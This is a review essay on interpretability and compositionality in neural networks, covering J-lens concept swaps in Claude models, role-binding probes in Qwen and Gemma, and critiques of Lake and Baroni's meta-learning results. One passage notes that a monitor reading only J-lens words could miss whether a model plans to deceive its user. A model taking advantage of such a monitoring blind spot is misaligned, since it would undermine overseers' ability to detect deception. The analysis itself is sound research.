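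The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of all patterns that can be made by adding together a limited number of J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, in positive amounts. Despite its name, the J-space is not a separate group of units or dimensions. There are more J-lens vectors than numbers in the stream, and together they may cover every possible direction. The limit on how many vectors a pattern can use at once sets the J-space apart.

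To find an activation's J-space component, an algorithm searches for the combination of this kind that is closest to the activation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the component accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The researchers also made vectors for particular concepts from the activations that followed requests such as "Tell me about lightning". The J-space component typically accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of these vectors.

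### Spiders, ants and France

To swap two concepts, the researchers exchange the amounts of the concepts' J-lens vectors in an activation. If the spider vector is (1, 0, 0) and the ant vector is (0, 1, 0), the activation (3, 1, 5) becomes (1, 3, 5). The third number stays the same because both vectors are zero in that position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the concepts spider and ant at every token changed its answer to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer for the new concept 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

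If the vector for "ant" overlaps with the vector for "6", swapping in "ant" also swaps in part of the answer, and the swap could work for that reason alone. The same worry applies to California and Sacramento. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the middle step with swaps of the answer itself at different depths. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17 per cent earlier, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

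In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2026) considers the related possibility that France and Paris share a general French direction, to which the model adds either "country" or "capital city" without any middle step. If so, swapping France should work about as well as swapping Paris. Nanda found this for some prompts in Qwen3.6-27B, but accepts that the timing in the Claude models rules out the shared direction as a general explanation. The original paper's overall findings also held up when Nanda repeated the main experiments on Qwen.

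For 90 questions, the researchers built a vector for the unstated middle step without using the J-lens, then split it into a J-space component and a remainder. The J-space component held roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance, but had much more influence than that share would suggest.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as intended (%) |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60 |
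| J-space component only | 61 |
| Everything except the J-space component | 28 |
| The same, with the J-space amounts held at their original values | 6 |

The last row suggests that the remainder worked mostly by restoring the concept to the J-space in later layers. A small component can have this much influence if later weights are sensitive to it. In the middle layers, the next perceptron amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. But part of the J-space's advantage comes from how it is defined, since the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

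The strongest evidence that these vectors are reusable parts comes from applying the same swap to several questions. The researchers replaced France with China in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the correct answer for China each time. They did the same with other countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The intended answer ranked first in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for number words. They tended to fail where the original concept's J-lens vector was barely active, which may mean the model represents small numbers in some other way.

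The same swap can work for one use of a concept and fail for another. After reading a Spanish passage, Sonnet 4.5 named García Márquez as a famous author in that language. When the researchers swapped the Spanish pattern for the French one, it named Victor Hugo instead. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. "Spanish" was among the top J-lens words in both tasks. As with the coloured shapes, whether the pattern is a part depends on which later units one considers.

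### Spider, legs, eight

A J-lens readout is a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues point out that finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" in it does not show how the model relates them. They left open whether the model binds these concepts to roles.

A J-space component is a sum of word vectors, so, like the plain sum (3, 4, 3) for "John loves Mary", it can fail to show which word plays which role. If spider and ant are equally active, as in (3, 3, 5), swapping them gives (3, 3, 5) again. The component could distinguish "the spider chased the ant" from "the ant chased the spider" only if the two amounts differed according to role, as in an onion code, or if another vector marked the roles.

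Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the last of which is trained to follow instructions. They used families of four sentences that vary a noun's role and its position independently. One family might be:

| | Doctor first | Doctor second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor as agent | The doctor treated the nurse. | The nurse was treated by the doctor. |
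| Doctor as patient (the one acted on) | The doctor was treated by the nurse. | The nurse treated the doctor. |

Averaging over the two positions removes the effect of word order, so any remaining difference between agent and patient must come from the role. The full set had 2,400 sentences, with three pairs of nouns and four kinds of construction.

The researchers first trained linear probes to tell whether a noun was agent or patient from the activation at the end of the sentence. One probe used the whole stream, another used the J-space component (at most sixteen J-lens vectors), and a third used what was left after subtracting that component. Because sixteen vectors can hold less information than the whole stream, they added a control with sixteen random directions. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

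| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Stream without J-space component | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random directions | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| J-space component | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

A linear probe can miss a role in a tensor product, so the researchers also tried probes that multiply pairs of activations. These did no better on the J-space.

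The near-perfect scores, however, come from probes trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns. When the researchers trained on two pairs and tested on the third, probes on the whole stream scored only about 28 per cent at the end of the sentence, well below chance, which the researchers attribute to how they set up the probe. At the noun itself, the probes scored between 59 and 64 per cent. The stream clearly distinguishes a doctor treating a nurse from a nurse treating a doctor, but these probes don't show that the pattern for "agent" is the same whether the agent is a doctor or a driver.

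### Pushing and removing

Next, Dawlah and colleagues tried to change a noun's role. Using separate sentences, they estimated the direction in which a small change to the activation most affected whether the model answered "doctor" or "nurse" when asked who treated someone. They then shifted the noun's activation along this direction, once towards agent and once towards patient.

A push could make the model more likely to output "doctor" whoever did the treating. The researchers therefore measured how the push changed the gap in scores between sentences. Suppose the score for "doctor" is 4 when the doctor is the agent and −4 when the doctor is the patient, a gap of 8. A push that adds 1 to both scores leaves the gap at 8, so its effect doesn't depend on role. A push that makes the doctor an agent should raise the score much more when the doctor is the patient than when the doctor is already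 the agent. If the scores became 4 and −1, the gap would shrink to 5.

In both Gemma models, the pushes moved the answers in the expected direction but did not shrink the gap. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the gap widened slightly, and a push along the direction for a noun absent from the sentence, such as "chef", widened it about as much. Qwen showed no role-specific effect either. So the pushes changed which noun the models tended to name without changing which noun they treated as the agent.

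This result is limited evidence about the J-space. The formula for the direction uses the whole activation and doesn't confine the direction to the J-space. The pushes may also have been too weak to change a role. To check their editing method, the researchers swapped "doctor" and "nurse" using J-lens vectors, the kind of edit that had worked in Claude. The probability of the other noun rose by less than half a percentage point in every model, and they had required five points in advance. They edited one token at one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts at every token over a band of layers. Nanda also expects interventions with J-lens vectors to be noisy, because each vector captures only part of a concept and a stronger push magnifies the error along with the concept.

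In the last experiment, they removed the ten most active J-lens directions at one token and layer. They compared how much this hurt the model on questions about roles and on questions about which of the two people fitted a professional description. The "extra loss" in the table is the share of the model's margin lost on role questions minus the share lost on description questions, in percentage points. These results are for removal at the noun.

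| Model | Role accuracy before (%) | Role accuracy after (%) | Extra loss | Extra loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.0 | 76.8 | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3 | 73.6 | 27.3 | 10.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 99.0 | 74.0 | 27.5 | 0.6 |

Only Gemma-3-27B-IT showed damage the researchers could attribute to binding, and the damage was similar with all three versions of the lens they tried. The loss in Gemma-3-12B was almost as large, but accuracy on the comparison questions also fell and the comparison failed a check the researchers had set in advance, so the result for that model is better described as unresolved than as clearly negative. Removing the directions at the end of the sentence had essentially no effect in any model.

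The damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT could occur even if its J-space contains no roles, because a binding needs a filler as well as a role. Removing the J-lens vector for "doctor" at the word "doctor" could leave later layers with a role and a poor record of who fills it. The model might still answer the other questions correctly because it can match a person to a professional description in some other way. Separating the two explanations would require removing only the vectors for the nouns, then only the other vectors.

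### Roles outside the J-space

The probes found little sign of roles in the J-space, which is a small component of the stream, but the rest of the stream distinguished the roles almost perfectly in the same experiment. McCoy and colleagues had already shown, by moving adjectives from one noun to another inside GPT-OSS, that a model can use such information in its answers. A monitor that read only J-lens words might therefore fail to distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model, even if the model represents the difference.

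Roles are also hard to find with the lens because it averages effects over many texts. For example, a marker like those in LLaMA might link the first name in a text to the first city. It makes "Paris" a more likely answer in one text, "Rome" in another, and something that is not a city in a third. Averaged over 1,000 texts, its effect on any particular word will be close to zero, like that of the second number in the "spider" example. The marker can therefore contribute almost nothing to any J-lens vector even if it is essential for pairing names with cities.

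A model may not need roles in the J-space, because each token has its own activation. "Doctor" can be active at one token and "nurse" at another, and attention heads can use markers elsewhere in the residual stream to select between them. The J-lens vectors would then supply the fillers, and the J-space at each token could contain a set of concepts without roles, even if the whole network represents who did what to whom.

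## Networks trained to recombine instructions: does systematic behaviour follow?

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) appealed to constituents to explain why thought is systematic, and challenged neural network researchers to explain it too. A network with reusable parts might still fail on some combinations of familiar parts, so finding such parts doesn't show that its behaviour is systematic. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tested the behaviour directly and claimed that a standard transformer, given special training, had met the 1988 challenge. Later tests of the same network make this claim hard to accept, but researchers disagree about what its failures mean for other networks.

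### A new language in every episode

Lake and Baroni used small invented languages whose instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. One of them works like this:

| Instruction | Output | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| dax | red | Names a colour |
| wif | green | Names a colour |
| lug | blue | Names a colour |
| dax fep | red red red | "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times |
| wif blicket dax | green red green | "Blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first |
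| dax kiki lug | blue red | "Kiki" swaps whatever stands on either side of it |

The rules can be combined. In "wif blicket dax kiki lug", "kiki" swaps green-red-green with blue, which gives blue, green, red, green.

Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, trains a network on many such languages so that it learns how to learn a new one. Each of the 100,000 training episodes had its own randomly generated grammar, so a word could name a colour in one episode and a rule in another. The network received the worked examples and a new instruction as one input and had to produce the right colours. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so the meaning of "dax" had to be in its activations, like the pairing of Bob with Rome.

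Twenty-five people studied 14 examples, then answered ten new instructions with exactly the right output 80.7 per cent of the time. The most systematic of the trained networks scored 82.4 per cent when the researchers sampled answers from its probability distribution, and 100 per cent when they took its most probable answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating every word into exactly one colour. But this resemblance is weak evidence that networks and people work alike, because the researchers had deliberately put such mistakes into the training data about as often as people made them.

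The method also did well on SCAN, a benchmark of commands such as "walk twice". In one SCAN test, "jump" appears only by itself in training, and the network must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice". A transformer with ordinary training got 99.27 per cent of these wrong, compared with 0.22 per cent after meta-learning. However, meta-learning swapped the words' meanings between episodes, so the network could practise with complex commands in which "jump" had a different meaning. On tests that required longer outputs or new sentence structures, the network got everything wrong. Lake and Baroni concluded that their method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes.

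### Both parts right, the whole wrong

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, examined how new the test episodes were. They trained their own copy of the transformer, which got 95.2 per cent of new instructions right on Lake and Baroni's validation set. Of the 200 grammars in that set, 178 used a combination of three rule forms that had already occurred together, with different words, in training. Only one contained a new rule form. The high score therefore shows mainly that the network can attach new words to familiar kinds of rule.

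They then tested instructions that combined two rules, here called f and g. Rule f swaps what is on either side of it, and g leaves the order alone. If a, b, c and d are words for colours, "a f b" gives b a and "a g b" gives a b. The result of a longer instruction depends on which rule applies first, and the 14 examples contained enough information to determine this. In one version, "a f b g c f d" works out as follows:

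1. "b g c" gives b c.
2. Swapping a with b c gives b c a.
3. Swapping b c a with d gives d b c a.

When the instruction was split in two, the network always answered "a f b g c", which covers the first two steps, correctly and was nearly always right about "b c a f d", which is the third. But it failed all 5,000 attempts at whole instructions of this form. The table shows its accuracy (%) on this form and on the form with f and g swapped.

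| Order of the rules | First part | Second part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, g, f | 100 | 98.8 | 0 |
| g, f, g | 100 | 100 | 2.6 |

The network was always right about instructions with three f's, so length can't explain the failure. On the first form, 80.5 per cent of its answers were d c b a, the result of treating g as another f. Training on human-like mistakes can't explain it either, because one of Lake and Baroni's own networks, trained without such mistakes, scored 0 and 2.0 per cent on the two forms.

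Feeding the network's first answer back to it as the start of the second part would give the right result at least 98.8 per cent of the time. The network's difficulty is therefore with doing both parts in one go. It may compute b c a and then fail to use it, or it may never compute b c a at all. We cannot tell which from the outputs, but we could look for b c a in the activations while the network processes the whole instruction.

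The failure was also selective, since the network's accuracy on other mixtures of three rules ranged from 26.1 to 98.8 per cent. Three-rule instructions were fairly rare in training, where about three-quarters of instructions used at most one rule, so the network had practised individual rules much more than combinations of them. Willkomm and colleagues reply that practising this particular combination would only add one more familiar structure, not the ability to work out new ones. That may be right, but they accept that only training on a wider range of grammars would show whether the failure disappears or just moves elsewhere.

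Two further tests suggest that the network fills familiar templates. When the researchers combined a familiar rule form with an output pattern never paired with it in training, accuracy was 95.3 per cent, about the same as for familiar pairings. When they put a rule word before its colour word instead of after it, accuracy fell to 45 per cent, even though the examples demonstrated the new order just as often.

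The other test gave a single word a two-colour meaning, such as blue yellow for "dax", and showed it only inside longer instructions. In 328 of 1,000 episodes, the network reproduced all 14 examples. But when given the word by itself, it produced a single colour every time, as it had for every colour word in training. It could use the examples to answer instructions that contained the word, but not to produce the word's meaning on its own.

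Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found failures that are even harder to reconcile with general rules. They tested 100 random instruction patterns on one of Lake and Baroni's networks, using every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 patterns, sometimes right on 24 and always wrong on 25. On one pattern, it was right 62 per cent of the time when the colour it had seen only in isolation was green, but 16 per cent when that colour was yellow. The rules are the same for every colour, so the accuracy of a network that had learned them should not depend on which colour it was.

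### What would count as meeting the challenge?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argue that neural networks have not yet learned systematic compositional abilities. Several of them also worked on the 2026 study. They say that a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, but that a single systematic network would not, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks can implement symbol systems. Woydt and colleagues argue that Lake and Baroni's method doesn't reliably produce systematic networks. They found a validation episode in which the network was right only 41 per cent of the time, partly because it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice".

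Reliability is a fair standard, and this method does not meet it. The argument about networks in general is weaker, because the evidence comes mostly from a transformer with 1.4 million parameters trained only on coloured-circle languages. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that the size and variety of a language model's training data could hide the same problem. Lake and Baroni's supplementary tests give this some support, since GPT-4 got only 58 per cent of their task right, but GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about today's models.

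Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) are much more optimistic in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*. Their co-authors are McCoy, Pavlick and Webb, whose experiments on lists, two-step questions and abstract rules appear in earlier sections. All five still see a gap in compositionality between networks and people, but think it is "smaller than ever before". Language models can combine ideas that probably never occurred together in training, as in a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. Even with GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67 per cent of the sentences it wrote had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data.

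Griffiths and colleagues accept that misspellings or capital letters can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and that common patterns in the training data can interfere with reasoning. But people aren't perfectly systematic either. For example, knowledge of the world distorts both people's and language models' judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. Griffiths and colleagues therefore propose using symbolic systems to describe the problems that minds have to solve, such as working out what a sentence means, and networks to describe how minds approximately solve them.

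Comparing networks with people is sensible if the aim is to model people, but it excuses a network's failure only if people fail in the same way. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly doubt that people would do as badly as the network on their tests, and Willkomm and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how people would do on theirs. Until someone tests people, we can't excuse a network's trouble with yellow on the grounds that people make mistakes too.

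Goodale and Mascarenhas also think that perfect scores would not be enough. They want to know why no mind can think one thought but not its rearrangement. Chalmers rejected a similar demand for a law. Lake and Baroni would presumably answer that minds become systematic through practice, since they suggest that children may also become more systematic through experience. This could explain how systematicity arises, but their own network still had large gaps after practice.

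In the abstract of a talk at the Australian National University, the philosopher Raphaël Millière rejects Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network must either implement a classical architecture or lack structure altogether. Millière, who worked with Wu and Geiger on the transformer that followed chains of variables, argues that transformers can combine vectors into representations with constituent structure, using attention for a "fuzzy" form of variable binding. The operations are independent of content, so an attention head that fetches a variable's value works the same way for a 5 and for a 9. They are fuzzy because attention also copies a little of the other values.

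This seems to be a change from Millière's slides *Compositionality Without Classical Constituency* (2022), which conclude that "compositionality does not require constituent structure". But the slides use "constituent" only for classical constituents, so both positions can be true.

A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could answer that fuzzy variable binding is just an imprecise implementation of ordinary variable binding. Whether the fuzziness matters depends on how much of a network's behaviour it explains. It explains some of that behaviour, such as language models' tendency to confuse neighbouring items in the middle of a long list. An account in which each name has its own variable would not predict those errors.

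### How behaviour and representation come apart

Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, think that much of this dispute conflates two questions: whether a network responds correctly to new combinations of familiar parts, and whether its internal representations consist of reusable parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim was about representations, whereas most benchmarks test behaviour.

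Behaviour can be systematic without systematic representations. In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) retell an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans about a language with ten names and ten predicates, and so 100 possible sentences. A speaker who knows the twenty words and how to combine them would understand exactly the same sentences as one who has memorised the meanings of all 100 separately.

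Evans suggested telling the two speakers apart by introducing a new name in a single sentence. The first speaker could then understand the name with the other nine predicates, while the second would have to learn nine more sentences. Lake and Baroni's tests work on the same principle, since one colour word appears only by itself in the examples. But a network can pass such a test by learning a template with a gap for any colour word, which is more than a list of sentences but less than a general ability to combine rules.

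The same problem affects real benchmarks. Vegner and colleagues cite Bastings and others' argument that simple modelling tricks can produce good scores on SCAN without structured representations. They also note that SCAN's random split probably requires only weak systematicity in Hadley's sense, because even a small part of the data is likely to contain each command in every position.

The opposite case is a network that represents the parts but doesn't behave systematically. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, trained transformers on tasks made from a few independent components. Vegner and colleagues report that the transformer failed on tasks that combined the components in new ways, even though one could decode a task's components from its activations. It had the information it needed but did not use it properly, and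 it succeeded only when Kobayashi's team changed the architecture to separate working out the task from carrying it out.

Separating the two stages doesn't always help. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (2024) describes transformers with a similar bottleneck. They extracted the right description of each task from the examples, but their later layers didn't use it well, and they generally did no better than ordinary transformers on unfamiliar data.

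Calling these representations systematic is generous, since a pattern that researchers can decode but later layers can't use passes only the first of the four tests for a constituent. Still, a behavioural failure doesn't prove that a network has no reusable parts, because later layers may fail to use them properly. Willkomm and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence against systematic behaviour and leave open what the network represents internally.

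How a network arranges its parts also affects whether later layers can use them in new combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that being able to decode features is not enough, but that a linear arrangement is. Suppose the pattern for every object is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Then

red star = red square − blue square + blue star,

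so the pattern for a red star follows from three objects that the network has already seen. In an ideal code of this kind, two examples of each colour and each shape are enough to classify every combination correctly. No such equation holds in a local code, although a probe can decode colours there too.

Larger networks may arrive at such codes without special training. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) found that increasing data and model size was enough for standard networks to generalise to new combinations of task components. They could also decode the components from the hidden activations of the successful networks with a linear probe. This is some reason to expect better results from larger models than from Lake and Baroni's small transformer, although decoding alone does not show that the components were responsible for the success.
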